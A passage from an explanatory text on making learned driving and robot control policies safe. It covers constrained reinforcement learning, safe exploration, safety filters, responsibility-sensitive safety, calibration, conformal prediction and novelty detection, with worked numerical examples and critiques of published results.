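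On the simulated robots, the method did far better than the theorem guarantees and kept the cost close to the limit. However, *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) reports that the method tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it badly, because its cost estimates are noisy and the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit.

### What a limit on expected crashes allows

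Even a perfect algorithm would make a policy only as safe as the constraint requires. If the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode and an episode is one ride, a policy that has one collision in every hundred rides satisfies it. At that rate, the 1.5 million driverless rides that Waymo completed in California in September 2026 would have included about 15,000 collisions.

Training also tends to produce policies that take as much risk as the limit allows, because taking risks usually earns reward. In the invented example, the best policy under a limit of 0.03 drives carefully on a randomly chosen two-thirds of trips and briskly on the rest. The limit also doesn't control who bears the risk. If the car encounters a pedestrian on a dark road on one trip in a hundred, a policy that hits all of these pedestrians but has no other crashes still meets the limit.

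The obvious remedy is to lower the limit. To match Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the limit for a five-mile ride must be about 3.4 injury crashes per million rides. By the $3/n$ rule, confirming that one version of a policy meets this limit would take about 900,000 simulated rides without an injury crash, and training produces a new version at every update. The simulator would also have to model such rare events accurately.

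Another remedy is a different kind of constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds, of which these show the main differences:

| Constraint | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average total cost per episode is at most $d$ | Rare disasters, if the average stays low |
| Chance | Probability of any unsafe moment in an episode is at most $\xi$ | Disasters in a share $\xi$ of episodes |
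| Every step | Cost stays at or below $\xi$ at each step, with probability 1 | Only harm that the cost does not measure |

Expected-cost and chance constraints differ when unsafe moments cluster. One policy might tailgate for ten seconds on one trip in a thousand, and another for one second on one trip in a hundred. Their average tailgating time is the same, but the second policy is ten times as likely to tailgate on any given trip. The probability of at least one unsafe moment cannot exceed the expected number of them, so limiting the expected number is a cautious way to satisfy a chance constraint. The two quantities are equal for a crash that ends the trip, so a limit of 0.01 on either would allow one crash in a hundred trips.

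An every-step constraint requires a policy to stay within a safety limit at each step, and the limit can vary over time, as a speed limit does. No policy can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision, because another driver can hit it while it is stationary. The constraint is therefore better suited to things the car controls, such as leaving enough room to stop. Enforcing it requires knowing what each action will lead to, as does using a filter to replace unsafe actions.

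### Staying safe while still learning

A policy that satisfies its constraint at the end of training may have crashed thousands of times along the way. This hardly matters in a simulator, but it would be unacceptable on a road or in a factory where a robot arm is learning a task beside workers. Keeping a learner safe while it tries things out is called safe exploration.

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) counted collisions and lane departures during training in the MetaDrive driving simulator. SAC and PPO are two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms.

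| Method | Violations in training | Training steps | Violations per 1,000 steps | Violations per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed penalty | 2,780 | 1 million | 2.8 | 0.87 | 83% |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 1,980 | 1 million | 2.0 | 0.78 | 71% |
| PPO, fixed penalty | 27,510 | 1 million | 27.5 | 4.12 | 67% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 15,460 | 1 million | 15.5 | 3.28 | 52% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 4,360 | 1 million | 4.4 | 1.71 | 21% |
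| Human oversight (their method) | 29 | 30,000 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 85% |

One method computes a risk score from the time to collision, any mismatch between the path's planned and actual curvature, and unusual lidar readings. When the score is high, the system blends a safer action into the policy's own. A human can take over at any time, and training then concentrates on the risky moments.

The supervised learner had 29 violations, compared with 1,980 for the Lagrangian version of SAC, mostly because it needed 33 times fewer steps. Per step, it was only about twice as safe. If the crashes are real, though, the total is what matters.

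In the table, switching from a fixed penalty to the Lagrangian method reduced violations for both algorithms, but it also reduced the share of successful trips by 12 to 15 percentage points. All the learners had far more violations than the human expert, who had 0.03 per episode.

Constant supervision is expensive. To decide when an expert should step in, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* uses several neural networks that predict what will happen next. The risk estimate is

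$$F = \beta\,\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\sigma}$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted chance of a safety violation and $\hat{\sigma}$ the uncertainty of the predictions. When $F$ passes a threshold, the expert takes control for a short time, and the policy then trains on what the expert did. The threshold drops when recent predictions have been poor, so the expert steps in sooner in unfamiliar surroundings.

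On 100 unseen simulated scenarios based on Waymo recordings, the trained policy had a collision rate of 8.8%, compared with 21.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. When the surrounding vehicles drove more dangerously, the rates were 13.2% and 43.8%. The expert in these tests was another trained policy, not a person. The only physical test used a small indoor robot moving at less than half a metre a second. It reached its goal in all 80 runs, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.7%.

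The risk estimate has a weakness in unfamiliar situations, where it matters most. The researchers calculate $\hat{\sigma}$ by averaging the noise each network predicts in the outcome, which is closer to aleatoric than to epistemic uncertainty. In a situation unlike any in the training data, all the networks could predict little noise and still be wrong. Disagreement among their predicted outcomes would be a better warning. The researchers caution that the estimate may be unreliable when sensors are degraded or the scenario is highly unusual.

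Control theory offers stricter methods. One lets the learner explore only where it can still return to a known safe situation. Another uses a barrier function, a formula that marks the boundary of a safe region, and restricts the learner to actions that keep it inside. City driving involves many variables, and a car cannot observe all of its surroundings. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, conclude that such methods still struggle under either condition.

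### Constrained training on recorded traffic

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested five constrained algorithms on traffic from two public data sets, Waymo's recordings and nuPlan. They gave each policy an extra input, a forecast of how soon it would next violate a constraint. They trained a separate network to make these forecasts from the policy's own simulated drives, labelling the moments before each violation with the number of steps left until it occurred.

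They trained on 5,000 scenarios from each data set and tested on another 1,000, all in MetaDrive. Each collision or departure from the road cost 2 points. The table shows results without and then with the forecast:

| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: completed | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
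| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

Only P3O improved on both measures in both data sets, and the cost on nuPlan roughly doubled for two algorithms. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.86, which are large by the usual convention but misleading. Under their formula, a rise in completed scenarios from 81% to 90% over 1,000 paired tests cannot produce an effect size above about 0.3, yet they report 0.85. They most likely calculated it from only the scenarios whose outcome changed.

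Even P3O with the forecast left the road in 9% of Waymo scenarios, compared with 2% when the simulator replayed the original drive, and its cost was about eight times that of the replay. The researchers give no separate collision rate. PPO-Lagrangian with the forecast had a mean cost of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 7.13, so a small number of very bad scenarios must account for most of the total.

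The forecast helped most clearly against sensor noise. Slight noise in the simulated lidar raised the safety cost of constrained policy optimisation from about 2 to more than 10, while the version with the forecast stayed below 3. A policy that meets a safety limit in one place may exceed it in another. TRPO-PID without the forecast had a cost of 9.70 on nuPlan after training on Waymo's data, about four times its cost after training on nuPlan itself.

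### Imitation plus reinforcement learning

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two approaches, using more than 100,000 miles of driving recorded by Waymo's fleet in San Francisco. Their training objective adds an imitation term to the expected reward:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recordings}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The second term favours policies that give a high probability to the action $a$ that the recorded car took in situation $s$. Because imitation teaches ordinary driving, the reward can be very simple. It penalises the policy only for coming within a metre of another object or the road edge, and the penalty grows as the gap closes. Both terms guide the policy in common situations, but the reward provides most of the guidance in rare ones.

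The researchers also trained a model to predict which recordings would lead to a collision or near miss if a Waymo planner drove them. These results are for policies trained on the most difficult 10% of the recordings. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road within a ten-second segment.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress along the route |
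|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Combining imitation with a safety reward reduced failures on the hardest segments by 38% compared with the best alternative. Across all segments, closed-loop imitation did at least as well and drove farther. The safety reward therefore shifted errors away from the dangerous cases, much as a harm-weighted loss does in perception.

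This study was done in simulation, so it isn't direct evidence about the software in Waymo's robotaxis. Pony AI describes a similar combination of imitation and reward for its "AI driver". Lu and colleagues had to choose the fixed weight between imitation and reward by trial and error, and they suggest explicit safety constraints as a next step.

### Self-play and incomplete rewards

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the vehicles in the simulator, so the traffic becomes more skilled as the policy improves. The best-known example is Gigaflow (2025), which used no human driving data. Its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). But the other cars in that test were also trained by self-play, and *SPACeR* (2025)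 warns that such policies can drift from human habits and fail to coordinate safely with people.

Training on more varied data can greatly reduce the collisions a driving policy causes. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested policies in simulation among simple rule-following traffic. The share of tests in which the policy caused a collision fell from 43% after training on 10 maps to 6% with 1,000 and about 4% with 50,000. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data reduced it from 29% to 17%.

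Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. Their policies did much worse, scoring about 30 out of 100 on one standard test in the CARLA simulator, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their models were only about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, but the researchers also traced many failures to the reward.

The policy lost points for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around it. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations examined. Most of the others occurred because CARLA counts a violation if the light changes before the car is fully inside the junction, whereas the training simulator did not.

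The policy also received no reward for stopping at stop signs or giving way to pedestrians. It usually stopped at junctions if another car was coming, but 14% of the observed stop-sign violations were dangerous. In 15% of tests with a pedestrian already walking over a crossing, the policy drove across in front of them. A constrained algorithm would not have helped, because it limits only the events that its constraints measure.

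The researchers suggest an extra penalty for running a red light. Some rules are harder to turn into a formula. For example, the researchers have yet to find a general way to calculate whether a car gave way at a stop line. They see human driving data as one solution, which would reintroduce imitation.

### From the simulator to the road

A policy can also learn to exploit physics that the simulator gets wrong. Early versions of the Tartu policy took sharp bends at speeds no real tyre could hold, until the researchers limited the available grip. They then randomly varied each car's grip, steering and acceleration without giving the policy these values. Without the variation in steering and acceleration, policies trained in their simulator made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little.

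The larger gap is in perception. The Tartu policy is given the exact position of nearby objects, even those behind walls, whereas a real detector misses some objects and misplaces others. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains policies that work from camera-like images and reports that they transfer to real images after light adaptation. That is encouraging, but real images in a benchmark do not change in response to the car's actions. ChauffeurNet's is the only driving policy described in this section that controlled a real car.

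### When caution causes crashes

Constrained training can push a driving policy toward staying still, because a car that never moves satisfies any limit on the crashes it causes. Wasif and colleagues found this when they removed the penalty that discouraged their system from overriding the policy. Average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and successful trips from 85% to 74%, while violations fell only from 0.75 to 0.72 per episode.

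Hesitation can also be dangerous. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a car driven by a policy trained only with reinforcement learning slowed down in the middle of a junction, and another vehicle hit it from behind. Their combined policy had this problem too. In 15 of the 40 failures they classified for that policy, another vehicle ran into the car after the car had departed from the recorded drive, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation.

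The simulation exaggerates this danger because the other vehicles replayed recorded movements and could not brake in response. Real drivers would avoid some of these collisions. A simulator with reactive traffic would give a more accurate estimate if its simulated drivers were about as inattentive as real ones. If they always brake in time, training will not penalize sudden stops for the collisions they can cause on real roads.

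One partial remedy is to reward the policy for making progress. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward let the car drive significantly further without a major loss of safety, while a large one made it drive worse.

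## Filters and monitors that guard a learned system while it runs

Training can make a policy's dangerous actions rarer but can't rule them out, so engineers add software that checks the policy while the car is driving. A safety filter replaces dangerous actions. A run-time monitor checks a component, such as the pedestrian detector, and raises an alarm when the car should not rely on its output. Some filters have a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if the car's estimate of where things are is roughly right. Monitors are meant to detect when that estimate is too far off.

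### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. In a car, the high-performance controller could be a learned policy, and the simple one could be a few lines of code that brake in a straight line.

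*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned policy's authority, so that it drives only while the conditions for safe driving hold. Nobody has to verify the policy itself. This suits companies that retrain their models often, because in principle the safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) covers only the checker and the fallback, and the developer can replace the policy without redoing the safety case.

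*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that nobody had stated precisely when this works, and that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks the conditions. Suppose, for example, that engineers measure the errors in a car's distance estimates while the old policy is driving, and set the checker's margins to match. A new policy that takes bends faster may produce larger errors, which would make the margins too small even though the checker hasn't changed.

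The fallback also has to take over early enough. A car doing 15 m/s with 10 m to go before a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A filter therefore has to keep the car within a smaller set of situations, those from which its actual brakes and steering can keep it safe indefinitely. Control theorists call such a set controlled-invariant. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2023) explains that finding a large one is the hard part of building a filter, because a small one severely restricts what the policy can do.

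### One obstacle and three filters

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 25 m from a stationary obstacle, and can brake at up to 6 m/s². The learned policy outputs a command to hold this speed. If the car braked fully now, it would stop in 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m, which is 6.25 m before the obstacle.

A control barrier function is a formula for this kind of margin. With $d$ as the distance and $v$ as the speed, let

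$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6}$$

The car can still stop in time as long as $h$ is not negative. The filter adds a rule about how quickly the car may use up the margin. Here the rule is that $h$ may not fall faster than $h$ itself, per second. As the margin shrinks, the car has to use it more and more slowly, so the margin never runs out. If the car brakes at $a$, the rule gives

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{v\,a}{6} = -15 + 2.5a \;\ge\; -6.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \ge 3.5$$

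The filter therefore requires at least 3.5 m/s² of braking. If the policy had proposed 5 m/s², the filter would not have changed it. In general, such a filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

The same car could instead use a reachability-based filter, which computes in advance the largest set of situations from which the car can stay safe, and intervenes only at the edge of that set. Rather than computing this set, a predictive filter simulates each proposed action followed by an emergency stop, and allows the action if the simulated car stops in time.

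| Filter | What it does here |
|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Brakes at 3.5 m/s² or more at once |
| Reachability | Allows full speed for another 6.25 m, then brakes at 6 m/s² |
| Predictive, checking every 0.1 s | Allows four more steps at full speed, then brakes at 6 m/s² and stops 0.25 m short |

The late filters interfere with the policy less often, but when they do, they brake as hard as the car can, which leaves almost no margin if the road is wetter than the model assumes. The barrier function is smoother, but it requires a suitable $h$, which is easy to find for one car and one obstacle but hard to find for a junction full of traffic.

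The standard reachability calculation is impractical for systems with many variables because it divides each variable into a grid. A drone with 12 variables and 50 grid points for each would need about 2 × 10²⁰ points in total. Researchers now train neural networks to approximate the answer, which works for larger systems but makes the filter itself partly a learned component.

The predictive filter avoids the advance calculation, but how much it permits depends on how good its emergency manoeuvre is. Rabiee and Safari trained a neural network as an additional backup controller, and the region in which the filter could keep the system safe grew as the network improved. They had no safety violations during training, though they tested only a simulated pendulum.

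### When the distance is wrong

All three calculations use the distance to the obstacle, which the car has to estimate. Suppose perception puts the obstacle at 27.5 m instead of 25 m. The filter then calculates a margin of 8.75 m, and the rule becomes

$$-15 + 2.5a \ge -8.75 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \ge 2.5$$

The mathematics is still correct, but the car now brakes more gently than it should. If the error stays at 2.5 m and the car brakes only as hard as the rule requires, it will still be moving at about 16 km/h when it reaches the obstacle.

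The obvious remedy is to subtract the largest likely error from every estimate. Subtracting 2.5 m corrects the misjudged obstacle's distance to 25 m, and the filter again requires braking at 3.5 m/s². But when perception is accurate, the filter treats the obstacle as 22.5 m away and requires 4.5 m/s². If the engineers had to subtract more than 6.25 m, the car could not brake hard enough to satisfy the rule.

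Errors in a robot's estimated position are harder for a safety filter to handle when the robot has to swerve around an obstacle. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) divides earlier remedies into two groups. Some add a safety term to the estimate, and these tend to allow collisions as the errors grow. Others look for one action that is safe for every position the robot might be in. Such a filter can become far too cautious in front of an obstacle, because the robot should go left from some of those positions and right from others.

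Their compromise assumes the worst about how quickly the margin shrinks on its own, but uses the plain estimate to decide which way to steer. They then trained a network to replace the worst-case calculation, which made the filter faster and less cautious but removed the formal guarantee. A four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted got through a field of obstacles with the learned filter, but hit one with an ordinary barrier-function filter.

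These methods need a known limit on the perception error. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes the standard robust barrier function as safe when perception errors are static and bounded, but a learned detector's errors are neither. They grow in fog, and when the detector misses a pedestrian completely, the filter has no distance estimate to subtract an error margin from.

### Shields compared with constrained training

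A shield is a filter that enforces logical rules. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) presents one for a simulated robot that uses lidar to navigate around obstacles. One rule forbids turning right when lidar detects an obstacle too close for the robot to turn without touching it.

Rules can conflict, so a robot in a tight corner might find that every action breaks one of them. Before using a shield, the researchers therefore ran a program that checks whether a permitted action exists in every possible situation. This turned out to be worth doing. One version of the rules never ran out of permitted actions in 500 test runs, yet the program found that it could. (By the $3/n$ rule, 500 clean runs only show that the failure rate is probably below 0.6% per run.)

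The collision rules alone often left the robot shuffling back and forth until time ran out. The researchers added a rule against repeating the same action in the same place, and had the shield choose the permitted turn closest to the one the policy proposed. The table shows the results with and without this full version:

| Policy | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, shield | Reached goal, no shield | Reached goal, shield |
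|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, A | 3% | 0% | 87% | 92% |
| Fully trained, B | 3% | 0% | 88% | 90% |
| Partly trained, A | 1% | 0% | 77% | 80% |
| Partly trained, B | 4% | 0% | 85% | 87% |
| A without its lidar | 78% | 1% | 22% | 69% |

Kim and colleagues trained five policies with a Lagrangian constraint and ran them without a shield. These policies collided in 5% to 9% of runs. The researchers call this a marginal improvement on ordinary training, but their figures show more collisions than it produced. The rates vary enough between batches of runs that constrained training may not have been worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

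The last row of the table is the most impressive because the shield protected a policy that could not detect obstacles. The shield itself still had lidar, and the researchers attribute the remaining 1% to gaps in what the lidar can detect. Calculating a replacement action takes too long for real-time use, which they leave as an open problem.

### Braking along the planned path

A filter can keep a robot safe but cause it to fail at its task. This happens easily with diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations and produce a short sequence of actions by gradually refining random noise. If a filter makes the robot swerve away from a person's hand, the robot may end up in a position that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the policy's next actions can be almost arbitrary.

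*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) solved this by letting the filter change the robot's speed but not its path. Up to a thousand times a second, the filter calculates everywhere the person could be in the next moments, given limits on how fast people move, and everywhere the robot could be if it continued briefly and then stopped. If the two regions overlap, the robot carries out the most recent stopping maneuver that passed the check. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the robot doesn't give the policy unfamiliar inputs.

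In the main test, a robot arm sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area. Without a filter, the policy completed the task in 77% of 30 runs, but it broke the safety rule in every run and was in an unsafe state two-thirds of the time. With the path-consistent filter, it completed the task in 80% of runs and recorded no violations. A barrier-function filter cut success to 43%. In simulation, average success was about 70% with the path-consistent filter and 4% with the barrier function.

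Not every task requires the robot to avoid contact. For taking a block from someone's hand or feeding them with a fork, the filter instead limited the energy of an impact, to 0.001 joules near the eye. (The measured feeding trials used a printed face.)

The comparison is a little unfair to barrier functions, since the obstacles in the tasks were moving people and objects that usually got out of the way. Braking along the path does not help a system get past an obstacle that stays put, a case Römer and colleagues leave for later work. A car needs both abilities, because it should usually brake in its lane for a pedestrian crossing the road but has to steer around a parked lorry.

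### What a policy learns behind a filter

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter need not make learning slower or the final policy worse, though many engineers expect it to do both. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which blocks exactly those actions that would take the system out of the largest controlled-invariant set. A policy that trains and runs behind the same perfect filter can eventually do as well as the best policy that never breaks the safety rule. In their simulated tests, filtered training produced no violations and matched or beat unfiltered training. Nobody has a perfect filter for a city street, so an overcautious filter may reduce a real policy's performance.

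The theorem requires the filter to stay on after training, with good reason. With the filter on, a policy that proposes driving into an obstacle may take the same action and earn the same reward as one that proposes going round it, so the reward does not teach the policy to prefer the safe proposal.

Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, showed the effect with a small wheeled robot and a single obstacle. The policy trained with a barrier-function filter learned to reach its goal from any starting point, but it drove straight through the obstacle when the researchers switched the filter off. The reward penalized collisions, but the policy had little chance to incur that penalty while the filter was on.

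Fading the filter out during training worked much better. The policy first learned to reach the goal and then, as the filter's share of each action fell to zero, learned to avoid the obstacle. When the filter's suggestions were not enforced and the policy was only penalised for deviating from them, it learned neither skill. The result fits the theory, although the test was very simple, with one obstacle in an arena 1.5 m wide.

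For a car, this means that a policy and its filter may not protect against each other's failures. *FAITH* (2026) lists as an advantage that a policy trained through the filter adapts to its interventions, which is true while the filter works. But if a perception error disables the filter, the car is left with a policy that has never had to avoid crashes without it. Fading the filter out during training and restoring it for road use would give two layers of protection, but the simulated car would have to be allowed to crash while it learns.

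### Responsibility-sensitive safety

A filter for road traffic also needs assumptions about what other people will do. If it allowed for every physically possible movement, a car could never pass a cyclist, because the cyclist might swerve into its path. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017, limits these assumptions to what others could reasonably do. It requires a car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on its right of way, to be careful where its view is limited, and to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

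RSS turns these into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$. The rear car takes $\rho$ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to $a$ in that time, and then brakes at $b_r$ or more.

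For two cars travelling at 15 m/s, with a response time of half a second, $a = 2$, $b_r = 6$ and $b_f = 8$ m/s², the minimum gap is about 15 m. If $b_r$ is only 4 m/s², the gap rises to about 26 m. For a stationary obstacle, the last term is zero and the car needs about 29 m with $b_r = 6$ m/s², so the car in the earlier example would already be too close at 25 m.

RSS is appealing because anyone can read its rules and check whether a car obeyed them, whatever policy is driving. Nobody crashes if everybody follows the rules, and if only the automated car does, others can still hit it but it should not be the cause. The constants are hard to choose. A front car that runs into a wall decelerates at much more than 8 m/s², and a car following 15 m behind could not stop in time. Larger constants would prevent that crash, but the longer gaps would reduce road capacity and encourage other drivers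 to cut in.

RSS also relies on accurate perception. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) simulated a car that follows another along a lane and uses the RSS formula for emergency braking. The 54 scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. When the car received exact distances from the simulator, all 54 were safe. When it used two learned detectors instead, it hit the other car or left its lane in 45, including every scenario in fog, rain or darkness.

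### Acting on the worst plausible estimate

As a correction, Miao and colleagues then trained a second network to take the detectors' output and produce a range of situations the car might really be in. The controller acts on the most dangerous of these. In the braking example, if the obstacle could be anywhere from 22 to 28 m away, the car would brake as if the obstacle were 22 m away, at 4.7 m/s² or more.

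The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and completed trips took only 2.8% longer than with exact distances. This is promising for such a simple method, though the detectors date from 2018 and 2023, and a current one might have needed less correction. Success also depended heavily on which of the three steering controllers was used. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, but only 6 of 15 with another.

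The researchers traced the 12 failures to moments when the true situation was outside the estimated range. On test data from new scenarios, the range contained the truth 91.2% of the time, but their proof of safety assumes 100%. A filter that relies on such ranges therefore needs an estimate of how often they are right, which is a calibration problem.

### Making confidence mean something

Many networks are too confident, and there is a cheap correction called temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant $T$ before the conversion:

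$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With raw scores of 4 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "background", the usual $T = 1$ gives 98% confidence in a pedestrian, and $T = 2$ gives 88%. Engineers choose the $T$ that best matches the stated confidence to the actual accuracy on images the network has not trained on. The National Academies note that methods like this need very little data because they adjust only one or two numbers. A car can also repeat the adjustment as it drives, for predictions it can soon check, such as where a pedestrian will be in three seconds.

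Calibrating with one constant for all images can't fix a detector that is too confident at night and not confident enough by day. The National Academies found no general calibration method for more complicated outputs, such as the possible paths of everyone at a junction.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a range to each prediction instead of a probability, with a guarantee of how often the range will contain the truth. It works for any network, however poor. To get 99% ranges for the distance to a pedestrian, an engineer could proceed as follows:

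1. Collect 999 cases that the network has not trained on and for which the true distance is available.
2. Calculate the network's error in each case. This is the case's score.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 990th as the threshold. Suppose it is 1.8 m.
4. From then on, report every distance as the network's estimate plus or minus 1.8 m.

The guarantee follows from ranking the errors. If a new case comes from the same source as the 999 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. In 990 of those places, it is no larger than the threshold, so the range contains the true distance with a probability of at least 99%. With $n$ calibration cases and an error level of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score at rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

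For a classifier, the method produces a set of labels. A clear image may get the single label "pedestrian", and a blurred one "pedestrian or cyclist". A planner can then choose a path that is safe in either case.

The engineer could also use the 1.8 m threshold as the margin that a robust filter subtracts from its distances. But the filter's proof holds only if the error always stays below the margin, and here the error will exceed it about once in a hundred cases. To lower that rate to one in a million, the engineer would need at least 999,999 calibration cases.

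### How a 99% guarantee can fail every time

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the range's misses can all come from one group. Suppose nine of the 999 calibration cases show people in dark clothing in heavy rain, and the network's errors are always larger for them than for anybody else. The 990th score is then the largest error among the other 990 people. In use, the range will never contain the true distance for people in dark clothing in heavy rain, but it will for nearly everyone else. It will still be right about 99% of the time overall, which meets the guarantee.

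Engineers can calibrate each scenario separately, which gives heavy rain its own guarantee. But at a 1% error level, the rank formula needs at least 99 cases per scenario. With only nine, the required rank is the tenth, which doesn't exist, so the only valid range is "any distance". The engineers also have to think of each scenario beforehand, and the car has to recognise when it is in one.

Even the average guarantee no longer holds if the new cases come from a different source. A threshold calibrated in Phoenix can't be relied on in Boston in January, so the car also needs a way to detect that its inputs have changed.

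### Noticing the unfamiliar

A novelty detector compares new images from the car with the images used to train the network. The network converts each image into an internal representation, a long list of numbers, and the detector raises an alarm if a new image's list is far from all those from training.

This works only if the network produces unusual numbers for unfamiliar things. The National Academies describe deep networks as "lazy" because they learn only the features that their training task requires. If a network could tell apart all the vehicles in its training data by their outlines, it may have learned nothing about whether a vehicle is upright, since they all were. It could then give an overturned van much the same numbers as an ordinary lorry, and the novelty detector would find nothing unusual. Training on more varied images helps, but nobody can be sure that the images vary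 in every way that matters.

Measuring how well the detector works raises a similar problem. Engineers can hold back some types of object during training, say mobility scooters and horses, and count how often the detector flags them. They can also vary the number of types held back and plot how performance improves. But if the detector flags 19 of 20 such types, that 95% rate will hold on the road only if the objects there resemble the ones held back, and the National Academies warn that nobody can check this before deployment. The committee also notes that collecting novel examples for training is paradoxical, because once developers have pictures of a new kind of object, they will usually want to train the main network on them, and the object is then no longer novel.

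The true miss rate of a detector is easier to estimate after release, when a fleet's operators can record the objects it missed. However, they discover some of these misses only because something went wrong.

An ODD detector has the narrower task of detecting when the car has left its operational design domain. For a system limited to freeways in daylight and good weather, it might combine satellite positioning with a camera that detects fog and measures the light. To train it, engineers try to surround the domain with examples of every way of leaving it that they can think of. They know what fog and dusk look like, so they can test this detector more easily than a novelty detector, particularly if a separate team collects the test data. The result still depends on whether the examples are representative.

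False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. Suppose a car leaves its domain once in 1,000 hours of driving and the detector checks every second. If one check in 100,000 gave a false alarm, there would be 36 false alarms for every real departure. An operator can rely less on such a detector by using information from outside the car, as Waymo did after the flooded-road incident.

### When stopping is the wrong response

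An alarm is useful only if the car can respond sensibly. Often the best response is to slow down. Slowing from 15 m/s to 10 m/s cuts the stopping distance in the braking example from 18.75 m to 8.3 m, which more than makes up for a perception error of 2.5 m. The National Academies suggest that the car could also turn up its headlights at night.

If the problem persists, the fallback has to take over completely. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight can't, and whether a car can stop safely depends on the road. A driver approaching at 30 m/s, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², needs 120 m to stop. A car that stops in a motorway lane 100 m beyond a bend is therefore fairly certain to endanger the traffic behind it, whereas the problem that made it stop might not have caused any harm.

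Pulling over would avoid that, but the car would have to find the edge of the road and a gap in the traffic using the same perception that the monitor flagged as unreliable. Pulling over can also cause serious harm, as it did with the Cruise car in San Francisco. So the fallback should rely as little as possible on whatever has failed, and should vary with the type of alarm. In fog, the car might leave at the next exit at low speed. If a camera fails, it might stop gently using radar, and after an unexplained impact it might stay where it is.

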